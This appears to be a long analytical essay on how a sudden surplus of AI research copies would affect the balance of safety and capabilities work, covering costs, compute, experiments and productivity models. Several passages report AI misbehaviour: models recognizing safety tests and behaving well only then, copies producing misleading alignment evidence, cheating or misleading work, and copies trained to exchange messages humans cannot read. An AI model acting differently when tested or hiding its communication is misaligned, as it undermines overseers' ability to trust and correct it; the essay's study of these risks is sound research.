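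Anthropic expects it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It thinks a pause by one company alone would accomplish much less and would mostly change who is in the lead. It acknowledges that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that every party to an agreement would have an enormous incentive to secretly break it.

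Conitzer's choice is all or nothing, but a company can split its copies between capabilities and safety, and a small safety share slows capabilities only slightly. If progress is proportional to labor, a company that moves 10% of its copies and chips from capabilities to safety needs about 11% longer to reach a given level, or 40 extra days for what would have been a year's progress. Moving half would double the time. Both delays would be shorter if extra copies bring diminishing returns. Competition is therefore a good explanation of why a company might refuse to put half the surplus into safety, but a weaker explanation of why it would refuse a tenth. Still, 40 days is longer than the one-month lead in Greenblatt's estimate, so in a very close race a company could lose its lead by moving even a tenth.

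### Measurability

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay about automating alignment research argued that capabilities research can ultimately rely on fairly easy objective measures, such as revenue from AI and, later, the world's production of chips and electricity, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own judgment, which may be wrong. Capabilities research may therefore be easier to automate, the commenter concluded, in which case no amount of work on automating alignment would remove the difference. Carlsmith replied that this was very possible, and that restraint on capabilities is extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds.

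Capabilities researchers don't have a score for everything either. As *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* explains, it's hard to tell in isolation whether a research idea is good, but good ideas eventually show up in benchmark results. A developer could also train an AI to make money with a simulated trading account, then a real one, then a whole company, and learn from the outcome each time. The risks would grow, but an irresponsible company could probably survive several failures. Alignment researchers can't learn this way from deploying a misaligned superintelligence, because nobody could correct the model after the catastrophe.

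That leaves indirect evidence, which can mislead. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that copies could convince people that a badly misaligned AI is safe even if none of the copies is scheming. The copies share parameters and training data, so they may all make the same mistake, and many results that seem to confirm one another could rest on that one mistake. Wei Dai adds in a forum comment that an AI that tries hard but isn't good enough at alignment research may produce solutions that look right even to itself.

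A model can also affect the evidence from its own tests. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) points out that a model can't fake high performance, but it may behave well only because it recognizes a safety test. When Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity during testing, it found signs of such recognition in 29% of transcripts, although the model mentioned it in only about 1%.

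The best reply comes from experiments on the parts of alignment that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated alignment researchers with Claude Opus 4.8 and had them work on ten failures, including deception, caving to users' mistaken beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tested each by training a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received its scores on three to five benchmarks. A method scored above zero only if it improved results on every benchmark, and an automatic check disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

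For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models, including one 4.7 times as large. Experienced safety researchers had proposed their own methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best of these after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

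Anthropic reports a similar result on getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. The result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and humans had chosen the problem and the scoring rule.

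So copies can do plenty of safety research that is measured by a score, but it is much less clear whether that research covers the most dangerous failures. Chen and colleagues note that some failures have no benchmark because nobody has seen them yet, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days, which makes each experiment slow. They worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability. Their worry is close to the premise about the ratio that the pessimistic view depends on, and they have some of the best evidence for automating safety work.

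### Compounding

Compounding is the capabilities loop from Carlsmith's essay, in which copies improve their own successors. Lermen describes it with a simple equation. Let C be an AI's ability to do AI research, and suppose that the rate of progress is proportional to it:

dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ

Here C₀ is the starting ability and k is a constant. Ability then doubles at regular intervals. Human researchers have long had exponentially growing compute, but they have not themselves become smarter or faster.

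Most safety research has no comparable effect on the researcher. A better test for deception, for example, doesn't make the next copy better at designing tests. A developer that wants as much safety research as possible by the end of the year might therefore assign its copies to capabilities research first and switch them to safety later, when each copy gets more done. But by then its models may be too capable for it to handle safely.

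But better copies can do either kind of research. If the split between safety and capabilities stays fixed, and safety research gains as much from better copies as capabilities research does, both speed up and the amount of safety research per step of capability doesn't fall. Compounding is harmful when developers keep postponing safety, or when safety depends on things that take a fixed amount of time. In Anthropic's words, more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates". Nor can it speed up much of the work of passing laws and negotiating international agreements.

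Lermen's equation also assumes that AI can overcome slow experiments, limited data, limited hardware and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Anthropic has already met a similar obstacle, because its engineers now produce so much code with Claude that human review has become a bottleneck.

Growth is already exponential. Lermen cites estimates that the computing power available for AI doubles every 7 months, while better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance every 8 months. Together these double "effective compute" about every 3.7 months (1 ÷ (1/7 + 1/8)). The surplus would shorten the window only if it pushed growth above this trend, and how far it could do so depends on how much research the extra copies produce.

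### Spillover

Even copies assigned to safety may speed up capabilities. The essay *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that people have to understand an AI better to direct it, and that in the process they will notice many things it could do better. It guesses that the first big capabilities gains from this understanding would come before the first big alignment gains.

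Reliability is a more everyday example. Carlsmith points out that cheating and misleading work hinder capabilities research too. A safety team that stops them therefore also makes capabilities research easier to automate.

Spillover can also work through deployment decisions. In a LessWrong post, Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. Leaders are unlikely to release a model while a legible problem remains open. Solving the problem therefore brings the release forward, much as capabilities research does, and leaves less time to work on the problems that leaders don't see. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe.

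There is little evidence on how large these effects are. The experiment by Chen and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because they tested whether their methods reduced general abilities, not how much the methods might improve them. Technical spillover may matter less during a surplus. If 99 of every 100 researcher-equivalents already work on capabilities, they would probably soon find most of the improvements that a safety team might find by accident. Some protective work, such as securing models against theft or designing ways to verify a slowdown, also reveals little about how to build a stronger model.

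Dai's argument is harder to answer, because a surplus would tend to favor work on legible problems. Copies are easiest to use on problems with clear scores, and company leaders already know about many of these. All ten failures in the main experiment have public benchmarks. A company could use its copies to fix such failures and release the model sooner, while less obvious problems remain unsolved. But Dai also thinks that making an obscure problem legible is almost as good as solving it, and copies could help with that. Chen and colleagues propose one such project, a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test for it.

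## The view that there will be no sudden surplus

Both the hopeful and the pessimistic view assume that a large amount of research labor will appear all at once when a developer has trained a capable enough model. Some people doubt this, for reasons that have little to do with safety. Weaker models may already do much of the research by then, so the new model would add less than one would expect from the number of copies. The first capable copies may also need so much computing power per task that a developer can run only a few of them, and the chips they would run on are already in use for other work.

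### Many weak copies before the first strong one

Lukas Finnveden (2023) argued in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* that the world should have a great deal of mediocre AI labor before it has any that matches a good researcher. He started from the same fact that creates the overhang, which is that training a model takes far more compute than running it. If a developer can run its best model in huge numbers, it could do the same with each weaker model that came before.

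His estimate begins with the world's AI chips in 2023, which could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. Finnveden imagines a developer training on a quarter of them for a year, with 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a ratio that comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022. The result is a model with about 11 trillion parameters. He allows 4 operations per parameter for each token, twice the theoretical number, because he assumes chips reach only half of their peak. The same chips could then produce

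10²¹ ÷ (4 × 1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 23 million tokens per second,

or about 500,000 streams at 50 tokens per second each. Finnveden treats this as a rough lower bound. A larger training run would support more copies, and after a smaller one the developer could rent more of the world's chips.

AI could contribute more than human researchers do even if each piece of its output were much less insightful than a person's. Denain and colleagues count roughly 10,000 people at the frontier AI companies. If one token were worth one second of a researcher's thought, 23 million tokens per second would equal 23 million researchers who never slept. To equal 10,000 such researchers, a token would need to be worth only about 1/2,300 of a second of human thought. Finnveden expected AI to do this by thinking at great length, splitting work into small tasks, and generating many solutions before picking one, which is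 much how coding agents now work.

Finnveden thought this would make the early copies easier to supervise, since a person could follow each small step. Developers could also reward steps that a careful reviewer finds sound, rather than whatever happens to work. Both advantages would shrink if developers trained groups of copies together until the copies exchanged messages that no human could read. He also expected much stronger models soon afterward, so the early labor would help mainly if people used it to buy time or make progress on alignment.

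If AI labor arrived gradually, the useful safety work would therefore happen earlier, and safety teams would get some practice at managing copies. Gradual arrival does much less to answer the pessimists, because a company that puts 1% of its AI labor into safety has the same ratio of safety to capabilities work whether the labor arrived in a day or over three years.

The argument depends on the models' large numbers and high speed making up for their lack of insight. If they can't, the surplus would be sudden. Finnveden says in a note that people would then dominate AI research until models "get it", after which the models would take over by a huge margin.

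### Few strong copies at first

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have improved their models partly by having them think longer before they answer. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that if a developer reaches a new level of ability by using a hundred times as much inference compute on each task, its chips can handle only a hundredth as many tasks, which reduces the number of copies it can run. Ord adds in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that the developer could instead keep the same number of copies and run them more slowly. Copies that Amodei expects to work at 10 to 100 times human speed would then work at human speed or slower.

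Ord gives a rule of thumb for comparing longer thinking with a larger run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The rule is stated in factors of ten.

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Under this rule, each order of magnitude of inference is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, so a hundredfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as 25 times more pre-training. This rate is within the range from earlier research, where ten times the inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training. The rule holds over only a few orders of magnitude, as does the tradeoff behind the "train once, deploy many" argument.

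Ord concludes that the longer-thinking model could take on only 1% as many tasks as an equally powerful model made by pre-training alone. This overstates the difference, because the pre-trained model would also need more compute to run. If the developer increases data and model size together, 25 times the training compute produces a model about 5 times as large, which needs about 5 times the compute per token. On a fixed number of chips, the developer could run a fifth as many copies as before with the larger model, and a hundredth as many with the longer-thinking one. The gap is then about twentyfold, which is still easily enough to reduce millions of copies to a modest workforce.

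The same reasoning applies to cost. If the first human-level systems were much cheaper than people, their owner could use the profits to rent chips for more copies, earn more, and rent again. But each tenfold increase in inference can make a system up to ten times as expensive to use. Ord thinks human-level AI could initially cost more than human labor, which would give safety researchers a chance to study it and political leaders a chance to see it before it transformed the economy.

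Greenblatt estimated the size of that first workforce in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He assumed that the first systems to match top human experts would cost ten times as much as the experts, that a leading company would have $15 million worth of compute per hour, and that an expert costs $300 per hour. An AI can also run for about four hours for every hour a person works. This gives

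$15 million ÷ $300 ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human equivalents.

The $15 million comes from tripling OpenAI's 2024 spending of about $570,000 per hour three times. So far the growth assumption has held up well. Two triplings give $5.1 million per hour, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $4.5 million per hour.

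Twenty thousand top experts would still be twice the entire staff of the frontier companies, so "scarce" is a relative term here.

### How quickly expensive copies become cheap

The usual reply to Ord is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls very fast. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought*, published in September 2026, measured the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% per quarter, or a factor of 13 per year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower decline for frontier models, by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, and attributed it to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms. In 2025, Epoch AI had estimated declines by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the milestone, but doubted that the fastest would last. Greenblatt's figure, a factor of about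 20 per year, rests on one comparison, between GPT-4 and the much cheaper GPT-4o mini.

| Estimate | Fall in cost per year | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *The Price of Progress* | 5 to 10 times | 12 to 17 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 9 to 900 times | 4 to 13 months |
| Greenblatt | About 20 times | 9 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 13 times | 11 months |

If an AI researcher at first costs ten times as much as a person, then at the most recent rate it would cost the same as a person eleven months later. Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents would become about 780,000 within a year if the company also tripled its spending on compute.

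Greenblatt expects a faster change. When a commenter asked how long the scarcity would last, he said three months or less seemed plausible. A tenfold fall in cost over three months is a 10,000-fold fall per year, much faster than any rate in the table, so he must be counting on AI to speed up the research that lowers costs. He adds that once expert-level copies are cheap, the developer could run substantially superhuman systems for what the expert-level ones cost at first. People would then have to deal with abundant expert-level AIs and a few much stronger systems at once.

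Falling costs don't make the newest abilities cheap, though. A passage quoted in Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) argues that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos might be very cheap a year later, but that Mythos 2 would not be cheaper than Mythos, because frontier abilities have been getting more expensive for years. Ord has since suggested, in a series introduced by *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, that the cost of having agents do longer tasks may be rising even faster than the length of the tasks. He also argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer thinking well, so developers have to keep paying for that thinking. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data on reinforcement learning is limited and that the cost of reaching a given ability falls fast anyway.

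These two trends are compatible. The rising cost of frontier ability determines how many copies a developer can run on the day a model is ready, and the number then grows at a pace set by the falling cost of fixed ability. Together, the trends suggest that the number of copies would rise steeply over about a year, unless the model is cheap to run from the start.

AI research labor in 2026 doesn't look prohibitively expensive. The agents in Anthropic's weak-to-strong supervision experiment cost about $22.50 per hour, by the figures in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That is far below the $300 per hour that Greenblatt assumes for a top expert, although the agents could not have replaced such an expert. But heavy use is expensive. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 of inference per day at customer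 prices, and the 90th percentile more than $7,000. For comparison, an eight-hour day at Greenblatt's rate costs $2,400.

### Chips that are already busy

The overhang calculation assumes that the training cluster is available to run copies of the model once training ends. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* finds this odd, because a developer that fills the cluster with copies has nowhere to train the next model. The essay's extremely rough guess is that a developer uses 60% of its compute for customers, 30% to train the next model and 10% for experiments, so every copy takes chips from one of these uses.

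The essay argues that research already depends more on experiment compute than on researchers, and concludes that a developer should run no copies of a digital researcher whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human. This goes too far, because the copies only have to be worth more than the least valuable thing the chips would otherwise do. OpenAI's researchers run agents all day to write code, fix infrastructure and monitor training runs, even though they don't think the agents have better ideas than they do.

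In 2026, even the least valuable use of compute was worth a lot. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion that year and that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. Second Thoughts found that rental prices for four-year-old H100 chips, which had been falling, were soaring. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* cites Bank of America analysts who expect the shortage to last through at least 2029. OpenAI dropped its video model Sora partly to free up chips, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026).

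The Sora decision also shows that a developer can move chips when it has a better use for them. The switch can be quick. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by 59%, and about 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. This suggests that researchers have plenty of work waiting for any chips that become available. It doesn't prove that a developer could turn a training cluster over to research agents in a week, because these chips moved from one kind of training to another.

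A small share of them would be enough for a surplus. If each chip ran five streams, as in the earlier illustrative fleet, 5% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would run about 435,000 streams. But a developer can't reassign every chip that runs its models. Cloud companies also serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to their own customers, on compute that Epoch AI estimates at around 10 to 25% of each developer's total. The developers may be unable to move those chips to research.

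A developer could also look for compute outside its own supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, and the AI labs of Google and Meta) probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's share was around 10 to 15%. The chips in operation worldwide were equivalent to 12 to 16 million H100s, depending on how long buyers take to install them. Epoch AI's later median estimates for the five developers, published in September, add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the higher world total and about half of the lower one.

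The remaining chips are also in use, probably for work such as recommending content, running open-weight models and training smaller companies' models. A developer with a very valuable new model would have to outbid their current users. Anthropic has done something like this by agreeing to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion per year. Colossus 1 alone has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, a quarter of Anthropic's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

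Leading AI developers will find less compute to rent if their own compute keeps growing faster than everyone else's. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute. Their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples, so they have about 80% within five years. If a surplus arrived late in that period, it would have to come almost entirely from the developers' own chips.

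A surplus is still possible when chips are busy, but running the copies means taking chips away from other work. If this turned out to be worth more than serving customers, the developer could start reassigning its own chips within days. Getting chips from other companies would probably take months.

### How gradual AI research labor has been so far

The record of 2025 and 2026 mostly supports Finnveden's gradual picture. Clark's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists METR's estimates of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate. They rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by early 2026. This growth was very fast, but no single model went from useless to expert. Epoch AI's index of general capabilities has likewise advanced in a straight line since the first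 reasoning models in September 2024, at 14 points per year compared with 6 for models that don't reason. A new method such as reasoning can therefore more than double the pace of progress even if no single release stands out.

Research labor inside the companies has followed a similar course. At Anthropic, code output per engineer began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed more steeply in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. At OpenAI, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked until June 2026. By mid-August, about eleven weeks later, they ran for roughly three times as many. That change took weeks rather than a day, but it might have seemed just as sudden to a manager who planned in yearly budgets.

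Estimates of what the agents contribute vary widely. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's researchers reported a fourfold gain with Mythos Preview, up from a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Todd doubts the gains were that large, because an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimates that AI made research engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast by April, up from about 1.4 times at the start of the year. Greenblatt expects that Anthropic gains more than OpenAI, and OpenAI substantially more than Google DeepMind.

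METR (2026) tried to estimate the gain at Anthropic from the growth in code. One version of its calculation, which assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, gives a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. The true gain would be lower if AI writes wordier code, or if researchers produce code that adds nothing to their research. Anthropic's own report on Mythos put the gain for research and development as a whole well below a factor of 2.

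These estimates differ on how much a single release can add. The researchers reported that Mythos doubled their productivity within weeks, which would count as a small jump. Greenblatt estimated an improvement of about 14% over the same months. His figure is more believable because engineers have badly misjudged their own speed before, but it is still one person's estimate. Either way, AI worked more hours than people well before it could replace them. Finnveden's stronger prediction, that AI would contribute more than people while still weaker than they are, remains unconfirmed.

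### What kind of model would still cause a jump

Gradual progress so far doesn't rule out a jump. People still do the parts of research that agents do badly, so extra copies of an agent have to wait for human attention. A model that could choose and direct research as well as a good researcher would end that wait for all the copies at once. This is Finnveden's exception, in which no number of weaker copies can supply the missing ability.

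For the jump to be large, the model would also have to be cheap to run from the beginning. Its new ability would have to come from better training, because an ability that depended on very long thinking would bring back the scarcity Ord describes. But long thinking can also be used to train a cheap model, as Ord explains with DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. The program's network could suggest a move without looking ahead, but it played better when a search used it thousands of times to look ahead. DeepMind had the network play 25,000 games against itself with this search, then trained it to predict the moves the search had found. The improved network needed less searching to play equally well, and DeepMind repeated the process many times. If a similar method works for research, a developer could use a few very expensive copies to train a model that does nearly as well at a fraction of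 the cost. The expensive stage would take place inside the company, and outsiders might see only the cheap model.

Gradual growth in the use of agents would make such a release take effect faster. A company that relies on agents already has the software, access permissions and a queue of tasks, so it could switch many of its agents to a new model almost immediately. The main delay might come from the company's own safeguards. The number of chips running Astra fell by more than half in the week after OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments, and a model able to direct research by itself would give a company even more reason for caution.

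## How much research the extra copies would produce

Suppose a developer has a capable model that is cheap to run, and enough available chips to run copies that multiply its research labor by a thousand. Its research output will rise by less than that. Copies working in parallel repeat each other's work, and they have to wait for chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. AI also can't yet do some research tasks, however many copies are running, so the copies end up waiting for people to do them.

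### Duplicated effort

A thousand copies of one model start with the same knowledge and habits, so many of them will try the same solution to a problem. The developer can give them different problems, but it will assign the most promising ones first, leaving less promising ones for the additional copies. Extra copies also do little to speed up experiments that must run in sequence because the result of one determines which is worth running next.

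Economists model the loss by raising research effort to a power λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, no effort is wasted. At λ = 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, a thousand times the effort gives about 32 times the progress.

Speed avoids much of this loss, because a fast copy can take the steps in order. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes a tenfold gain in research labor as every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, and doing everything ten times faster, including talking and reading. This differs from turning every researcher into a team of ten, since ten people don't get ten times as much done in an hour as one person. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people.

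A developer might therefore do better with fewer, faster copies, even though they produce less text in total. Dean's thousand chips could run either 440,000 copies at ordinary speed or 1,000 copies at thirty times that speed. Suppose research labor equals the speed of the copies multiplied by their number raised to the power λ. At λ = 0.5, the slow copies provide 663 units of labor and the fast ones provide 949. The fast copies provide more labor whenever λ is below about 0.56.

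### Labor and experiments in one formula

Experiments take computing power, and there is a simple way to include it. Greenblatt uses a model in which the pace of software progress, meaning better algorithms and training methods as opposed to more chips, depends on two inputs:

pace ∝ labor^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace of research. If labor rises a hundredfold and experiment compute stays the same, the pace rises by a factor of 100^0.55, or about 12.6. If the copies also run on half of the chips that had been running experiments, that figure is multiplied by 0.5^0.45, or about 0.73, and the pace rises by a factor of about 9.2.

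| Increase in labor | All experiment compute kept | Half kept | A tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.5 times the pace | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 12.6 | 9.2 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 times | 45 | 33 | 16 |

Labor here means something close to Cotra's sped-up researchers. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt defines a fourfold gain as AI help so useful that the company would be indifferent between keeping it and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. Having a hundred times as many workers is a smaller gain than having the same workers run a hundred times as fast. If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many workers would count as ten times the labor, and the pace of research would rise 3.5-fold.

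With 12.6 times the software progress, models would improve less than 12.6 times as fast, because part of their improvement comes from additional chips. On the growth rates Lermen cites, speeding up only the algorithms by 12.6 times would make effective compute grow about 6.4 times as fast.

The formula also suggests how a developer should divide a fixed stock of research chips between running copies and running experiments. If copies do all the research labor and run on a share x of the chips, the pace is proportional to x^0.55 × (1 − x)^0.45, which is highest at x = 0.55. Duplication lowers the best share, to about 38% if λ is 0.5. The exact split matters little. Without duplication, giving the copies only 30% of the chips would put the pace about 13% below its maximum. So even when experiments are a serious constraint, it can make sense to use a large share of the chips to run copies instead.

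These results depend on the shape of the formula, which has no upper limit, so enough additional labor produces any pace of research even with experiment compute fixed. The formula seems a fair approximation for a threefold or tenfold increase in labor. For a thousandfold increase it is close to a guess, because nobody has seen a research organization with a thousand times as much labor per experiment as it used to have.

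### Whether more thought can replace experiments

In March 2024, interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies of each person worked at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which would provide 900 times the labor. In this scenario, the copies ran on additional chips and did not reduce the compute for experiments, which kept growing as it had in earlier years.

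The five researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so extra labor would not speed up progress enormously.

Greenblatt's formula gives about 42 times the pace for 900 times the labor, which is twice the top of their range. Copies duplicating each other's work could explain the difference. If the 30-fold increase in speed counts in full, but the 30-fold increase in the number of copies counts only as 30 to the power 0.5, effective labor rises 164-fold and the formula gives about 16 times the pace.

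The interviews are more useful for explaining how extra labor could get more out of the same chips. Copies could watch every experiment and stop the hopeless ones early. They could catch subtle mistakes, including questions that a researcher realizes make no sense only after seeing the results. They could also choose work that needs little compute, such as writing better prompts, building the software that turns a model into an agent, or fine-tuning (giving an existing model a small amount of further training).

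The researchers disagreed about how much the choice of experiments could improve. One thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much anyone can learn from past experiments. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that the copies would pick more of those.

Running smaller experiments is the most obvious way to save compute, and more labor should help a lot with these because the time it takes to write the code often limits them. But small experiments can give misleading results. One interviewee pointed out that training with human feedback works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-2 or GPT-1. A team that tested the method only on the smaller models could have abandoned it.

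The five interviewees were a tiny sample drawn from the interviewers' professional networks, and they were guessing before coding agents were very useful. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025) later used company data to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and research compute, which measures how well one can replace the other. If the elasticity is above 1, plentiful labor can make up for scarce compute without limit, but if it is below 1, the available compute caps how much research any amount of labor can produce. Greenblatt's formula corresponds to an elasticity of exactly 1.

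Whitfill and Wu use 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying far more compute per employee, that suggests they could use compute in place of people. Whitfill and Wu relate compute per employee to the relative price and estimate an elasticity of 2.58, so labor and compute look like good substitutes.

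Another version of the estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, because researchers at frontier companies need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models keep growing. It calculates this number by dividing the company's research compute by the compute needed to train a frontier model. The price of an experiment, unlike the price of compute, rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor produces no additional progress without extra experiments.

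These answers imply very different gains from the labor surplus. If labor and compute start out equally important, multiplying labor by 100 while holding compute fixed multiplies research effort by about 35 at an elasticity of 2.58, but does not increase it at an elasticity of zero.

The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. For the same year, Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research and development as on final training runs, though the two papers may define research and training differently. An error in the assumed ratio would distort the results only if the true ratio changed over time. The second result would be distorted most,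 because a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

The first version has better data behind it, but if raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models shouldn't change the elasticity, and in fact it changes it enormously. The truth probably lies between the two versions, since researchers can get more from an experiment by thinking harder about it but can't do without experiments. Greenblatt's middle value is therefore a reasonable default, though there is very little evidence for it.

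### Tasks the copies can't do

The models discussed so far treat labor as a single quantity, which implies that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that on this assumption some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The same objection applies to copies of a model that can't do some part of the job.

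Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, therefore divides research into tasks. AI can do a share a of them, and the remaining 1 − a are human-only. L is the number of human researchers, and X is the amount of AI labor in researcher-equivalents. The number s measures how well tasks substitute for each other. At s = 0, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and as s approaches 1, doing more of one task makes up better and better for doing less of another. If the developer assigns people and copies in the best possible way, its research capacity is

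R = [a^(1/s) × X^((s − 1)/s) + (1 − a)^(1/s) × L^((s − 1)/s)]^(s/(s − 1))

This holds when a is at most X/(L + X). Above that, AI can do so many of the tasks that people would be more useful helping with some of those, and capacity is L + X.

To see what unlimited copies would do, let X grow without bound. Because s is below 1, the exponent on X is negative, so the whole first term shrinks to zero. What remains is a ceiling:

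maximum R = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − s))

In the simplest case, s = 0, the ceiling is L ÷ (1 − a). If AI takes over half the tasks, people can put all their time into the other half, and research capacity doubles. More copies can't raise it further, because people are already doing their half as fast as they can. When tasks can partly substitute for each other, the ceiling is higher, because the copies can partly compensate by doing much more of the tasks they can do. At s = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration, the ceiling is about 5.9 times the human labor when AI can do half the tasks and about 366 times when it can do 90%.

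Real developers would have a limited number of copies. The table gives research capacity for several amounts of AI labor, as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 researcher-equivalents per human | 100 per human | 1,000 per human | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 | 366 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 | About 134,000 |

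Going from 10 to 1,000 researcher-equivalents of AI labor per human raises research capacity by only about a third when AI can do half the tasks, but nearly twentyfold when it can do 90% of them. Each time the share of tasks only humans can do halves, the ceiling on capacity rises by a factor of 5.9, so a model that can do a few more kinds of task may increase capacity more than any number of additional copies of the old one. A jump in ability could therefore put to use surplus AI labor that had built up unnoticed. A company might have 100 researcher-equivalents of AI labor per person for months while its research capacity stays at around five times the human level. If a new model then raised the share of tasks AI can do from 50% to 90%, the same amount of labor would bring capacity to 68 times the human level.

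The ceiling is very sensitive to s. At s = 0.5, it would be 4 if AI can do half the tasks and 100 if it can do 90% of them. At s = 0.8, the corresponding ceilings would be 32 and 100,000.

The value of a is also hard to determine for any real company. When one of OpenAI's agents finishes a long task with some human help, one could count the whole task as automated or count the help as a small human-only task, and the two choices give quite different ceilings. Human review of code at Anthropic is more clearly a human-only task, at least until the company trusts an AI reviewer.

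Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs the copies but not the compute for experiments, and Tadepalli says it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would hold research back. One way to include both constraints is to use Tadepalli's research capacity as the labor term in Greenblatt's formula. With 100 researcher-equivalents per human, if AI can do 90% of the tasks, capacity rises 68-fold and the pace of software progress rises about tenfold. If AI can do half the tasks, the pace rises about 2.5-fold, and even unlimited copies would raise it only about 2.7-fold. Duplicated work would lower all of these figures.

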